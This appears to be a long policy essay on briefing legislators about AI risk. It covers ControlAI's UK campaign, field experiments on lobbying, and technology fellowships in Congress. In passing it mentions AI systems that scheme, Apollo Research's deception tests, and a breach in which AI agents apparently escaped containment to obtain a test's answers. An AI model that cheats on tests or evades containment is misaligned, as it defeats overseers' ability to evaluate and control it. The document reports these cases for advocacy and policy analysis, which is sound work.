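**Starting from what the listener knows.** García Martínez borrows a rule from the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky: when an explanation fails, the speaker has usually gone back only one step in the reasoning when two or more were needed. Before claiming that an AI system can scheme, for example, an adviser should explain that developers train AI systems on data and do not write their behaviour line by line. It also helps to add that a system needn't be conscious or evil to scheme.

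Hidden assumptions can also make briefings harder. One parliamentarian told ControlAI that a company's board would stop any system that posed unacceptable risks. García Martínez suggests asking whether boards always prevent harm, and most people quickly see that they don't. Others are defeatist and ask how governments could control AI if they can't keep videos of suicides off the internet. She replies that nobody can uninvent a technology after its release, so the rules have to come first.

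A parliamentary aide once told her that ChatGPT was good only for chicken recipes, "and not even very good ones!" Arguments about superintelligence won't persuade someone who has found AI that unhelpful, but a concrete case might. In 2025 she used laboratory tests by Apollo Research, which studies deception in AI models. Advisers can now use the July breach of Hugging Face, and they should describe it accurately. It is good evidence that companies can fail to contain their systems, but much weaker evidence that the systems seek power, since the agents were apparently trying to get the answers to a test.

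**Comparisons with other industries.** Engineers have to show that a bridge will carry several times its expected load, drug companies run trials in phases, and regulators certify aircraft before they carry passengers. García Martínez argues that AI is comparably risky, so its makers should also have to demonstrate safety first. A listener who disagrees must argue either that the other rules are too strict or that AI is different.

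The second reply is better. Engineers know how to calculate what load will break a bridge, but there is no agreed test of whether a superintelligent system would stay under control. The comparison supports a duty to demonstrate safety, but a legislator can't learn from it what the demonstration would involve. One example is enough, because people enjoy talking about bridges and the discussion can use up the meeting.

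A member who signs will have to explain why to constituents and colleagues, and can't just say that the pitch was compelling. ControlAI therefore relies on short lines that members can repeat, such as "AI is grown, not built", and on Amodei's remark that researchers understand perhaps 3% of how these systems work. Its advisers bring polls, including one by YouGov in which 87% of British respondents wanted developers to prove their systems safe before release. They also bring newspaper articles, which members often ask to keep.

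García Martínez keeps about 80% of the pitch constant and uses the rest to try new arguments, preferably on aides first. Aides ask more questions than legislators do and are more candid about what they didn't understand.

### The record, and why it proves little about effect

By mid-May 2025 García Martínez had briefed more than 70 legislators. Just over a third were MPs, about as many were peers, and the rest came from the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures. One in three signed, although people had told ControlAI at the outset that no legislator would accept such strong wording. The number of signatories passed 100 in December 2025, according to California Insider's *More than 100 UK lawmakers back call for regulations on advanced AI*. It had reached 125 by 5 May 2026, with 93 at Westminster and 32 elsewhere. On 30 July Ahmed still gave it as "more than 125".

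The May figures come from *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach*, an EA Forum post that lgonza co-wrote. It reports more than 160 meetings by about three full-time advisers, or about ten a month, and a conversion rate of about 48.5% among people who did not support the campaign before they met its staff. The rate excludes anyone who signed without a meeting.

At that rate, 160 meetings would produce about 78 signatures, so perhaps 47 of the 125 came by other routes, such as email. The later meetings also seem to have gone better. If 23 of the first 70 legislators signed, about 55 of the next 90 (61%) must have signed to reach 78. The pitch may have improved, or legislators may have felt safer signing once many colleagues had. But the early and late figures may also have been counted differently.

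ControlAI started later abroad, and with fewer people. In the US, the equivalent of 1.2 full-time staff met 18 members of Congress, and aides in more than 90 offices, in about nine months. In Canada, one person met 100 legislators in the same time, which is faster than the British team. Andrea Miotti (2026), who runs ControlAI, reports that the number briefed in Canada and Germany rose from about 50 to more than 100 in two months, with one staff member in each country. He also credits this work with a series of hearings in the Canadian Parliament. Neither source gives signing rates for these countries, which would be more informative than the number of meetings.

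The campaign shows that a small team can get meetings and signatures, but it is much weaker evidence that the briefings changed anyone's mind.

Lgonza and the co-author took the numbers from the impact report, website and staff of ControlAI, which ran the campaign. Both belong to Torchbearer Community, which some of ControlAI's staff founded, and they let ControlAI comment on their draft. They disclose all of this. An outsider can check the published names of supporters, but not the number of meetings.

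Legislators who accept a meeting are also probably more curious or more worried than those who ignore the invitation, so a team that met every legislator should expect fewer than half to sign. The campaign had no comparison group either. In the same months, AI systems improved quickly and the press covered their dangers more, which might have won over some signers anyway. ControlAI could have separated its own effect from that of the news by choosing at random whom to invite first. The post's comparison with eight other British campaigns can't separate the two, because it measures how fast campaigns recruit.

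Finally, a legislator's signature doesn't commit them to vote for a law. By August ControlAI's *Superintelligent AI* page was calling for a prohibition, a much bigger request than regulation. *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* (Stan, 2026) reports that in September more than 70 MPs and peers, including 15 former ministers, asked the prime minister to back Sobel's ban. That is an impressive number for so strong a measure, but the government replied that the bill was not the right approach. Its second reading was due on 13 November. Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up* explains that bills from individual members rarely become law and mostly serve to put pressure on the government.

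The campaign was weakest at turning ordinary members' support into influence over ministers. Lgonza's post reports at least 530 ministerial meetings with the AI industry and its allies from late 2024 to the end of 2025, against about one with ControlAI. Lgonza acknowledges that the comparison is uneven, because ControlAI aimed mainly at members outside the government. Those members are easier to meet, but a British government with a majority can ignore them. A new team should probably spend some of its time on ministers' advisers and civil servants from the start, even if those meetings yield no signatures to report to donors.

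### Bringing the experts into the room

ControlAI's advisers rely on the authority of scientists, but a legislator with enough standing can invite the scientists themselves. Senator Bernie Sanders did so for a briefing scheduled for 16 September 2026, first reported in *Sanders convenes senators for AI briefing amid mounting alarm* (Curi, 2026). According to *Bernie Sanders convenes a private Senate briefing on AI dangers* (Stan, 2026), the plan was a private hour for senators of both parties with Hinton, Max Tegmark and Ajeya Cotra. Tegmark co-founded the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for caution about AI. Cotra had investigated the Hugging Face breach as an independent researcher, so she could answer factual questions about an event senators had read about.

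Nobody from the leading companies was due to speak, but those companies have their own access to legislators. Altman had met senators individually in July, a week after OpenAI admitted its part in the breach, according to CNA's *OpenAI's Sam Altman discusses rogue agent and new AI models*.

Asked how long lawmakers had to act, Hinton answered "Maybe a year, but not much more than a year", according to NDTV Profit's *'Godfather of AI’ Geoffrey Hinton Warns Congress To Act*. A deadline gets attention, but it can also damage the credibility of people who repeat it. If September 2027 passes without a disaster, sceptics will quote the line against advisers who used it.

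Sanders said afterwards he sensed growing urgency among members of Congress, according to Cumhuriyet's *Nobel ödüllü bilim insanı Geoffrey Hinton yapay zeka konusunda uyarıda bulundu*. A week later, on 23 September, he introduced a bill to ban superintelligence and pause advanced development. A companion bill followed in the House the next day. The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban* reports that both bills went to committee and neither has become law.

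The briefing should not be credited with these bills. *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI* (Perrigo, 2026) had already described the effort to ban superintelligence on 8 September. Two days later, *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) reported that senators from both parties might introduce a separate safety bill within a week. The briefing did not win over the House leadership either. On 29 September the Speaker, Mike Johnson, promised "steady hands" but no legislation (Roll Call, *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House*, 2026).

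Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) judged in *The strongest AI bills yet* that Congress had three serious bills on frontier AI by 4 December. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. But an election and more incidents had happened since September, and the sequence of events gives no evidence that one hour of briefing that month led to the bills.

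In July researchers told MPs that the UK cannot rely on continued access to the most advanced AI. A day later a Commons committee published a report whose conclusions closely echo their research, according to Oxford Martin School's *Oxford researchers warn Parliament that the UK cannot rely on access* (2026). The committee almost certainly wrote its report before the briefing, so any influence the researchers had on it must have come earlier.

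A private session lets senators ask basic questions without embarrassment, which García Martínez's listeners also valued, but unlike a hearing, it leaves no public record. On 30 September, a Senate subcommittee heard testimony from Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI forecaster. His five-minute talk, in *Senate Testimony Sept 2026* (Kokotajlo, 2026), is a useful model. He says who he is and why he resigned, then explains what the companies are trying to build and that they plan to do it by automating their own research. He says that AI already writes almost all the code there before he gives his forecast, a 50% chance of full automation by the end of 2028. To describe the future he fears, he uses a comparison any senator can follow, likening people to the board of a company whose entire staff is AI.

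The present bills lapse when the new Congress sits in January, and their sponsors will have to introduce them again, so a briefing before then can still affect the text. It isn't yet clear which committees will matter most. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that the incoming Speaker had not ruled out a special panel on AI, while some future committee chairs were lobbying against one. Until that is settled, staff of the Senate Commerce Committee are a sensible place to start, because Sanders's bill went there.

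### Whether to open with extinction

ControlAI leads with extinction because its staff believe in the danger, and García Martínez argues that campaigners who share this belief help no one by hiding it. Leading with extinction is also practical, because a legislator who worries about fraud or children's safety will want a law on that and has little reason to sign a statement about superintelligence. Miotti even argues, in *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it*, that slowing AI down would do nothing about the threat, so someone who holds that view can't get what they want by talking about nearer harms.

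Nearer harms deserve more weight in a briefing for a civil servant. Officials can't sign campaign statements, and they work within a remit. Dealing with a breach of a company's servers, or with a foreign supplier that cuts off access, is some official's job, but usually no official is responsible for addressing the risk of extinction. Nearer harms also matter to people who think the larger danger is overstated, and acting on them is useful even if those people are right.

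Some speakers combine the two. At a public panel that Sanders held in April, Tegmark put the risk of civilisational collapse from unregulated AI at probably well above 20%. He also described meeting a mother whose son died by suicide after long exchanges with a chatbot, as Broadband Breakfast's *Sanders Convenes Chinese and American Computer Scientists to Warn of Threat* (2026) reports. The story makes the subject easier to relate to, but the two harms need different laws, and a listener may well leave wanting only a law about chatbots.

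ControlAI's record shows that opening a briefing with extinction risk does not put every legislator off. It can't show that this opening works best, because the signing rates cover only briefings that began this way. Presenting the risk as a national security issue is a middle course, because defence and security officials already plan for unlikely disasters. Both the statement and Browne's commentary use this framing.

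When an adviser asks a legislator to act on superintelligence, it seems right to raise extinction early, in the words of the 2023 statement. With an official, it is better to start with the July breach and ask whom OpenAI should have told, and how soon. The adviser should still explain before leaving that many leading scientists fear something far worse. An official who later finds this on the organisation's website will wonder what else the adviser left out.

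### Telling support from politeness

Politicians rarely tell a visitor that a meeting wasted their time, so García Martínez discounts praise and looks at what they do. She also watches when they take notes, though not what they write, because a note straight after a key point suggests that the point mattered to them. The most useful signs are actions that require some sacrifice from the legislator.

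| What the legislator does | What it costs | What it suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Thanks the adviser and asks questions | Nothing | Politeness or curiosity |
| Takes notes, keeps the articles | Almost nothing | Interest in a particular point |
| Introduces a colleague, sponsors an event | A favour or some time | Willingness to be linked with the subject |
| Signs a named statement | Having to explain it in public | Agreement with that wording |
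| Writes an article or speaks in a debate | Time and reputation | Ability to make the case without help |
| Tables an amendment or a bill | Goodwill among colleagues | Desire for a particular law |
| Votes against the party's instructions | Possibly a career | Support that survives pressure |

The numbers fall quickly further down the table. About 46 of ControlAI's signatories in May were MPs, but only 11 MPs co-sponsored Sobel's amendment, and some of those 11 may not have been signatories.

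A team should record the furthest step each legislator has taken, with the date, and ask for the next step at the end of every meeting. It should also ask what the legislator would not support, since someone who signed in support of regulation may oppose a ban. If an office agrees to a third meeting but has so far given only its time, the team should probably meet with someone else instead.

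## Field experiments on what changes a legislator's position

Nearly half of the legislators who met ControlAI's advisers signed its statement, but nobody knows how many would have signed without a meeting. Field experiments can answer this kind of question, because researchers give a real briefing, invitation or poll to randomly chosen legislators and compare them with the rest. Most experiments so far have concerned small, uncontroversial measures, and the one closest to AI safety recorded clicks and webinar sign-ups rather than legislators' positions.

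### Briefings from a caucus staffer

In 2015 Adam Zelizer, then a doctoral student, worked as an unpaid intern in a southern US state legislature for the veterans' caucus, a group of legislators with a shared interest in veterans' issues. He prepared one-page reports on 16 bills about veterans and drew four at random to discuss with each of 76 legislators. The reports explained what problem a bill addressed, what it would cost and how it would change the law. Legislators also heard that the caucus had not endorsed any of the bills. Zelizer recalled in the Niskanen Center podcast *Policymakers Follow Informed Expertise* (2022) that a meeting covering all four bills took about 15 minutes.

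Zelizer then counted cosponsors, the legislators who publicly add their names to a bill. *How Responsive Are Legislators to Policy Information?* (Zelizer, 2018) reports that legislators cosponsored 8.1% of the bills they had not discussed with him and 13.5% of those they had, a gap of 5.4 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.1 to 9.6). The gap is 5.0 points after adjusting for differences between legislators and between bills. His dissertation, *Legislating while Learning* (2018), gives the details.

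This is an increase of more than 60% over the starting rate, but the absolute effect is small. For any one bill, Zelizer had to brief about 20 legislators to gain one cosponsor. Since each meeting covered four bills, about five meetings produced one extra cosponsorship. Effects this small are hard to detect. With a single bill, he would have needed roughly 500 legislators in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the effect, and no American chamber has that many members. Using 16 bills gave him 1,216 legislator-bill pairs to compare.

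The content of the briefings probably mattered, not just the reminder that the bills existed. Zelizer tested this by looking at bills that reached the floor, which every member would have heard of anyway. The effect on those bills (5.8 points) was about the same as on the others (5.2 points).

The briefings seem to have mattered mostly to legislators who were already sympathetic. Among those with an average record of cosponsoring the same bills as the sponsor, a briefing raised the cosponsorship rate from 5.1% to 10.7%. It made hardly any difference to those who had little in common with the sponsor. This pattern is less certain than the main result, because it weakened when Zelizer measured sympathy using only the previous session's records.

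One bill had a serious drafting error, and the briefings criticized it. Legislators who heard about the error were about 16 percentage points less likely to cosponsor the bill and 17 points less likely to vote for it. Zelizer warns against relying on a single bill chosen afterwards, but the result is consistent with legislators responding to what they learned, not just to a pleasant visit.

Briefings also influenced legislators who did not attend them. Legislators in this state shared offices in pairs, and their assistants sat in a common room and talked all day. After repeating the experiment in 2016, Zelizer estimated in his dissertation that the effect on an officemate was nearly 80% as large as the effect on the person briefed. In the Niskanen Center interview, he said about 60%. A team that counts only the legislators it met will therefore underestimate its effect.

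In another of Zelizer's experiments, a bipartisan caucus of first-term members discussed randomly chosen bills at its meetings. Discussion increased both cosponsorship and votes for those bills. The gains were largest among members who did not belong to the sponsor's party. These members normally supported such bills less than their own ideology would predict, and discussion almost closed that gap.

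### The same information from a lobbyist

*The Limits of Lobbying* (Camp, Schwam-Baird and Zelizer, 2023) reports four experiments with three lobbyists: a disabled veteran who campaigned on veterans' issues, an employee of a private college, and the president of a trade association for colleges and universities. All three had good relationships in the legislature they lobbied.

| Lobbyist | How the information arrived | Support counted | Rate without it | Rate with it | Estimated effect in points (standard error) |
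|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Veterans' advocate, 2016 | In person | Cosponsorship | 16.3% | 13.5% | −1.2 (2.1) |
| College lobbyist, 2016 | Email | Tweets | 2.9% | 1.4% | −1.4 (1.4) |
| College lobbyist, 2017 | Email and post | Tweets | 3.4% | 2.4% | −0.9 (1.7) |
| Association president, 2018 | Email | Tweets | 0% | 0% | 0.0 (0.0) |

The true effect probably lies within about two standard errors of each estimate, a range that includes zero for all four. But the email experiments are weak tests because hardly anyone tweeted, and in 2018 nobody in either group did. The college lobbyist also asked every legislator in the study to tweet but sent the research to only some of them, so those two experiments measured the effect of adding a fact sheet to a request, not the effect of the request itself.

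The email experiments also left out party leaders, whom the college lobbyist needed to contact regardless. All four began after the bills were drafted. Camp and colleagues acknowledge that lobbyists may have more influence earlier, when they can affect which bills are written and what those bills contain.

The veterans experiment is more useful because it included a second messenger. A caucus staffer gave the same information to other legislators, again chosen at random. They cosponsored 26.7% of the bills he explained, compared with 16.3% in the control group. The gap is misleading because, by chance, he explained two popular bills unusually often.

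Suppose, for example, that 70% of legislators cosponsor a popular bill and 10% cosponsor an ordinary one, whatever anyone tells them. If an eighth of the bills in the control group are popular, the average cosponsorship rate is 17.5%. If a fifth of the staffer's bills are popular, his average is 22%, so he appears to have gained 4.5 points even though he persuaded no one.

Once the researchers allowed for differences between bills, the staffer's effect fell to 4.0 points, with a standard error of 3.1. The 95% interval runs from about −2 to 10 points, which includes zero. Camp and colleagues nevertheless describe the staffer's information as influential. This is plausible because the 2015 experiment found an effect of similar size with more than twice as many briefings. The evidence that he did better than the advocate is weaker. Their estimates differ by about 5 points, and a rough calculation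 puts the standard error of that difference at nearly 4.

The staffer was the same person as in 2015, so he was Zelizer, one of the researchers. He and his colleagues believe legislators trusted him because he worked for a caucus that took no side, but he may have just explained bills better than the advocate did. With only one person in each role, the experiment can't separate these explanations. A briefing team can reasonably assume that insiders have an advantage, though this hasn't been established.

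Two earlier experiments that Camp and colleagues discuss also suggest that facts alone rarely win support for a lobbyist. In one, a phone call from an interest group's staff had no effect on legislators, though calls from constituents may have had some. In the other, a lobbyist raised legislators' public support for a budget item by 12 points by taking their aides to dinner, but lobbying aides inside the capitol did not work.

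### Research for mayors who can act alone

Cosponsoring a bill is only a step towards a policy, but researchers in Brazil followed information through to a change in what governments did. For *How Research Affects Policy* (2021), Hjort, Moreira and colleagues worked with a nonpartisan confederation of municipalities that was holding a convention for mayors. They randomly invited 881 of 1,818 mayors to a 45-minute session on letters that remind people to pay their taxes. A presenter described trials in which such letters had improved payment, and each mayor received a printed summary.

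Between 15 and 24 months later, the researchers asked municipal officials whether their governments sent the letters. In the control group, 32% did. Attending the session raised the probability by 10 percentage points, but only 37.9% of the invited mayors attended, so an invitation raised it by about 4 points. The 4-point figure is more useful for a team planning a seminar, because the team can't make invitees attend.

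In a separate experiment with 764 municipal officials, Hjort and colleagues found that officials would give up lottery tickets worth about $36 on average to learn the results of a study on early childhood programmes. Large studies changed their beliefs more than small ones. About a quarter of the officials didn't change their estimates.

The mayors' experiment is the strongest evidence that research can change policy, but the conditions were favourable. A Brazilian mayor can send reminder letters cheaply and without winning a vote, and the mayors already trusted the host. Hjort and colleagues also can't rule out that a recommendation without any research behind it would have worked as well.

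### Telling legislators what their voters think

Butler and Nickerson (2011), in *Can Learning Constituency Opinion Affect How Legislators Vote?*, tested a different kind of information, the opinions of legislators' own constituents. They surveyed 10,690 people in New Mexico about spending proposals that the governor was putting to a special session in 2008, and sent half of the legislators, chosen at random, the results for their own districts. These legislators were much more likely than the others to vote in line with their constituents' opinion. Sharing poll results can therefore increase votes against a proposal as well as for it, so a campaigner should check the results before sharing them.

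Later work is more discouraging. In *Correcting Bias in Perceptions of Public Opinion Among American Elected Officials*, Kalla and Porter (2021) invited 2,346 legislators to use an online dashboard of their constituents' views. Despite repeated outreach, only 11% opened it, and those who did were no better at judging what their constituents thought.

The two results are compatible. Butler and Nickerson sent each legislator a number about an upcoming vote, while Kalla and Porter asked legislators to look up opinion on several issues. A Danish experiment gives some reason to think that politicians care about public opinion. In *Which Information Do Politicians Pay Attention To?*, Roman Senninger and Henrik Seeberg emailed more than 6,000 candidates about four weeks before an election, offering a report on climate change or schools. Statistics and public opinion attracted more interest than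 news stories or the attention of rival parties, according to the summary in PoliSciData's *Why Politicians Click*. National polls like the ones ControlAI brings to meetings are therefore probably less useful than a district figure about a specific bill.

Information also has to reach someone with influence. In *Campaign Contributions Facilitate Access to Congressional Officials* (Kalla and Broockman, 2016), a political organisation asked 191 congressional offices to meet some of its members. Senior officials attended three to four times as often when the request revealed that those members were donors as when it called them constituents. The experiment shows that donations increase access to officials, not that they change a legislator's position. A team without donors should expect to meet junior staff and prepare material that those staff can pass on.

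### Researchers in Congress, and emails about AI

*Lawmakers' use of scientific evidence can be improved* (Crowley and colleagues, 2021) tested longer contact in the US Congress by randomly assigning offices and researchers to a programme that brought them together over child and family policy. Afterwards, offices in the programme reported that they valued research more for understanding issues, and the bills they introduced used more research evidence. The study doesn't show that the offices changed their positions or that more of their bills passed.

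The experiment closest to AI safety took place in late 2021, a year before ChatGPT was released. For *Narratives and Expert Information in Agenda-setting* (2023), Schiff and Schiff worked with a think tank to email more than 7,300 state legislative offices. Some offices received expert information, some a story, and some only background on the think tank. Each type of email had two versions, one presenting AI as a matter of economic and technological competition and the other as an ethical issue. One of the stories was about Robert Williams, whom police wrongly arrested because of facial recognition.

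*In shaping AI policy, stories about social impacts are just as important* (Schiff and Schiff, 2024) reports that expert information raised legislators' engagement by 28% over the control group and stories raised it by 34%, a difference too small to matter. The ethical and competitive versions of the messages did equally well, regardless of party, so a team doesn't have to present AI as a race with China to interest a legislator. Penn State describes five email trials about substance use that also suggest personal stories can attract legislators' attention.

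Those percentages are relative, so a rise of a third could mean that 4% of offices clicked on a link, compared with 3% in the control group. Such emails can get very little attention. When invited to a survey after the experiment, only 129 offices took part, about 2% of those contacted. More importantly, a legislator who clicks has shown only interest.

### Whether the results apply to AI laws

The effects are likely to be smaller for AI. In the state where Zelizer worked, 579 registered lobbyists represented 737 groups, none of them a veterans' group. Supporting an AI bill, by contrast, can bring organised opposition. Transformer's *The GOP consultancy at the heart of the industry's AI fight* describes Leading the Future, a network of campaign funds whose backers include the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Its first target was Alex Bores, a New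 York assembly member who was running for Congress, and a 15-minute briefing won't remove other legislators' fear that they will be targeted too.

AI has also become more partisan. *How New Issues Become Polarized* (Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff, 2026) draws on a survey of 129 state legislative offices and a study of debates over AI bills in Idaho, Colorado and Illinois. Between 2019 and 2022, legislators from both parties often compromised and deferred to nonpartisan experts. This became harder as lobbying grew more coordinated and proposals moved from soft measures to stronger rules. Zelizer told the Niskanen Center that he would expect colleagues to influence each other less on contested issues, where legislators already know more.

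Even an easy bill can fail after winning support. One of the veterans' bills would have stopped military training courses from using up students' scholarship credits. It was popular in principle but would have cost the state at least $200,000 a year, and it did not pass. A new AI regulator would cost far more, and a ban on superintelligence would require companies to give up their central plan.

However, information should help most when legislators are uncertain, and most of those García Martínez briefed knew little about AI. In the email experiment, legislators in states that had not yet passed AI laws were more likely to engage. They may only have been curious, but curiosity is still useful to a team offering briefings.

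Heavy lobbying may make a neutral source more valuable. Axios' *The exclusive Democratic group chat shaping AI policy* (2026) reports that Bores set up a group chat with legislators from other states after they noticed lobbyists "sometimes saying different things to different people". If legislators discount information from lobbyists, as Camp and colleagues believe, they do so whether it comes from AI companies or from advocacy groups such as ControlAI.

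Some AI proposals, such as protection for whistle-blowers, are narrow and cost little, so they resemble a veterans' bill more than a ban does. For these proposals, one extra cosponsor for every 20 legislators briefed is a reasonable first guess. That estimate is probably too optimistic for a ban or a power to stop training runs, though no experiment has measured by how much.

Even if briefings matched the optimistic figure from Zelizer's state with all 44 Republicans in the next Senate, they would produce about two cosponsors, half the Republican votes a contested bill would need. Briefings may help find sympathetic Republicans, but the rest of the votes will have to come from bargaining, public pressure or events.

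### What a briefing team should change

A team that sends its own advisers to every meeting should try to have some of its research presented by people who already work for the legislature, such as committee counsel or caucus staff. Rutgers (2024) argues that the most influential intermediaries may be people already inside government, though this comes from a study plan, not results. Sludge (2026) reports that executives from Google, Meta, Amazon and other companies already brief committee counsel and chiefs of staff who oversee AI legislation, on trips that a nonprofit organises and calls educational. Google and Amazon have both listed the nonprofit as one they fund.

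The insider must be free to criticise the material. Zelizer's reports gave the costs of each bill, and his briefings described the flaws in one bill. A staffer who passes on an advocacy group's memo as neutral research risks losing the trust that makes the briefing useful. The group should put its name on what it supplies and include the best objections.

A bipartisan caucus is the natural place to start. The House has had an AI caucus since 2017 and the Senate since 2019, and Zelizer's experiment with first-term members suggests that discussing a bill in a bipartisan group can win over people from the other party. Bores's group chat can spread information quickly between states, but only among Democrats. Where legislators share offices or staff, the team should also brief the assistants and give them a page that makes sense on its own.

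Committee members are worth meeting early because colleagues follow their votes. The political scientist Christian Fong told the Niskanen Center that when members of Congress joined a committee mid-session, colleagues who had often cosponsored their bills then voted with them about four more times per session on the committee's subjects. The study was not a randomised experiment, but most of the committee changes it used were unrelated to an election.

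The team should also separate the explanation from the request. Zelizer asked for nothing on the caucus's behalf, which may be part of why legislators listened. After a neutral briefing, a declared advocate can return and ask the legislator to cosponsor one provision, such as a duty to report serious incidents. The advocate should bring the provision's cost, one concrete case and, if it helps, a poll from the legislator's district. This visit should happen while the sponsor can still change the text, because a legislator who objects to one clause may sign once it is removed.

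## Building technical knowledge inside governments

Officials can retain what they learn in a briefing. More than a year later, Brazilian mayors who had attended a session on tax letters were still more likely to send them. But sending the letters was a single, simple task that they could do alone, while a legislator working on AI needs help each time a lobbyist offers an amendment or a committee rewrites a clause. The Great American AI Act, a draft that two members of the House released in June 2026, runs to almost 270 pages, according to Transformer's *How to fill Congress's AI knowledge gap*. Legislators need someone on staff who can read it and explain what it would do.

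### How lobbyists become the experts

Ashtari, Abbasi and Barnert (2023), in *Perspectives of California Legislators on Institutional Barriers and Facilitators to Non-Partisan Research*, interviewed 24 people, mostly California legislators and staff, about how research informs health bills. One interviewee described hearings that covered 25 to 30 bills at a time. Staff in a hurry turn to lobbyists, who answer questions faster than academics do. A research staffer with no scientific training said lobbyists were "really helpful" with studies the staff couldn't digest. Because of low pay and term limits, many people also leave before they learn where to find better sources.

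Budget cuts made this worse. The legislature shrank its staff and closed the Assembly Office of Research, which one interviewee said left lobbyists as the subject experts. The study covers one state and one subject, and six of the 24 interviewees worked in legislative research, so they had their own reasons to want more of it.

Congress's Office of Technology Assessment produced about 750 reports between 1972 and 1995, when Newt Gingrich's campaign for smaller government ended it. Its last annual budget was $22 million, or about $45 million in today's money. Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic together spent slightly more than that on lobbying in 2025, according to figures from Transformer, though not all of the lobbying concerned AI.

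Companies also teach aides on trips they help fund. *Staffers Drafting Federal AI Bill Took Industry-Funded Trip to Visit Tech Giants* (Shaw, 2026) describes a trip to Austin, where a dozen aides met executives and lobbyists from companies that want Congress to override state AI rules. Such a trip may well be informative, but an aide with no other source can't tell what the hosts left out.

### Placing technologists in offices

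Two American programmes pay technical people to work in government for about a year. Binghamton University's *Apply for the Horizons Fellowship and Launch your Tech Career* (2026) describes the terms of the Horizon Fellowship, run by the nonprofit Horizon Institute for Public Service. TechCongress' *Application & Fellowship Resources* describes the other programme, which serves only Congress, and TechCongress' *Apply to Our Fellowship Programs* lists its pay. Horizon Institute for Public Service's *Senior Program Associate (Accelerator & Fellowship)* and Roll Call's *Trading startups for statutes* (2026) report how many people the programmes have placed.

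| | Horizon | TechCongress |
|---|---|---|
| Hosts | Congress, federal agencies, think tanks | Members' offices and committees |
| Selection | Written questions, interviews, references, a short paid work test | Two essays, a policy memo, an anonymised first review, two interviews, references |
| Training | Part-time and remote from January to March, ending with a weekend in Washington | Three weeks in January |
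| Finding a host | April and May | About three weeks after training |
| Base pay, by experience | $78,000, $130,000, or $190,000 and above | $73,500 or $96,720 a year (2026) |
| Term | Six months for juniors, otherwise a year, with possible renewal | Ten months or a year |
| Placed | More than 80 by early 2026 | 140 by February 2026 |

Fellows and offices choose each other, and the office directs the fellow's work. According to TechCongress' *How to host a fellow*, ethics rules bar the office from adding to a fellow's stipend, and a Senate office must register the fellow with the Ethics Committee within 30 days and then every quarter. Fellows may not replace regular employees, so TechCongress won't send one to the same office two years running. This stops an office from depending permanently on outside money, but the office loses its expert after a year.

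TechCongress fellows start in January 2027 and should reach their offices by late February, in time for the new Congress's first hearings. Most Horizon fellows will arrive in the summer. An office that wants help with a bill this winter should therefore contact TechCongress now. Committees that require security clearances may be reluctant to take any fellow.

Much of the fellows' work is reading bills, meeting interested groups and advising colleagues. Some also organise hearings or draft letters to companies. Fellows don't always work on the subject they hoped to. Victoria Houed told Roll Call that she had wanted to work on consumer protection but was placed with the Speaker of the House and helped write a report on competition in digital markets. TechCongress says that fellows rarely get a law passed during their term and doesn't judge them by whether they do.

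Horizon says over 90% of its alumni took full-time jobs in policy or government. TechCongress says about a third of its fellows stay in government, a third go to think tanks or civil society, and a third return to industry in policy roles. These figures can't be compared, because a "policy" job may be outside government. The number of fellows who became permanent congressional staff is more useful. TechCongress (2026) counts 35, out of more than 130 fellows placed by then.

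Congress seems to have too few jobs for the technology fellows who want to stay. Travis Moore, the founder of TechCongress, said in 2023 that two-thirds of its fellows wanted to stay in Congress and just under a third could. Kevin Kosar, who studies Congress at the American Enterprise Institute, objects that people who leave within a year or two can't build up lasting expertise. People with influence over congressional budgets would probably do better to seek funding for permanent technical posts than for more fellows. Donors can't create those posts, but they can ask a programme to compare its fellows with applicants who narrowly missed selection, which would show how many fellows would have entered government anyway.

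### Who pays for the advice

In October 2023 Politico's *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* reported that Open Philanthropy, the grant-maker Karnofsky co-founded, was funding the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows through Horizon. Three senators who led work on AI legislation each had a Horizon fellow working on AI or biosecurity. Horizon listed its fellows on its website, so Fortune (2023) went too far in describing the arrangement as covert influence.

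Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at Berkeley, feared that a focus on extinction would distract lawmakers from present harms such as bias and misinformation. Other critics pointed to conflicts of interest. Dustin Moskovitz, Open Philanthropy's main funder, was an early investor in Anthropic, and Karnofsky is married to Anthropic's president. Tim Stretton of the Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog, argued that fellows should not work on issues in which their funder has specific policy interests.

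Horizon's director, Remco Zwetsloot, replied that the programme pursues no policy goals, doesn't screen applicants for their views on AI risk and doesn't direct them to particular offices. Moskovitz promised to put any return from Anthropic into philanthropy. The Senate offices that responded said senators or senior staff direct the work. In a 2022 document that Politico found, Open Philanthropy said it would consider candidates who shared its interest in catastrophic risks, but also that it valued ideological diversity and required no particular worldview.

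AI companies have also helped pay for fellows. Bordelon (2023), in *Key Congress Staffers in AI Debate Are Funded by Tech Giants*, reports that Microsoft, OpenAI, Google, IBM and Nvidia supplied about 35% of the money for six AI fellows in the Senate. The American Association for the Advancement of Science ran the program and said the companies had no say in which fellows were chosen or where they were placed. But the idea for the program came from Craig Mundie, a former Microsoft executive who was advising OpenAI at the time.

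The dispute has continued. The Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence* reports that another Moskovitz fund, Good Ventures, gave Horizon $11.8 million in 2023. It also names two fellowships that involved export controls. Many supporters of effective altruism, a philanthropic movement with close ties to Open Philanthropy, favor these controls as a way to keep advanced chips from China. By then Horizon had placed nine fellows in Republican congressional offices and six in Democratic ones. Horizon responded that hosts alone decide what fellows do.

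These articles document money, subjects and personal ties, but they don't show that a donor told a fellow what to write. Donors can still influence policy by deciding which subjects get extra staff. A senator with a free expert on engineered pandemics and nobody who understands biased hiring software will probably do more about pandemics. Zwetsloot's assurances don't address this kind of influence.

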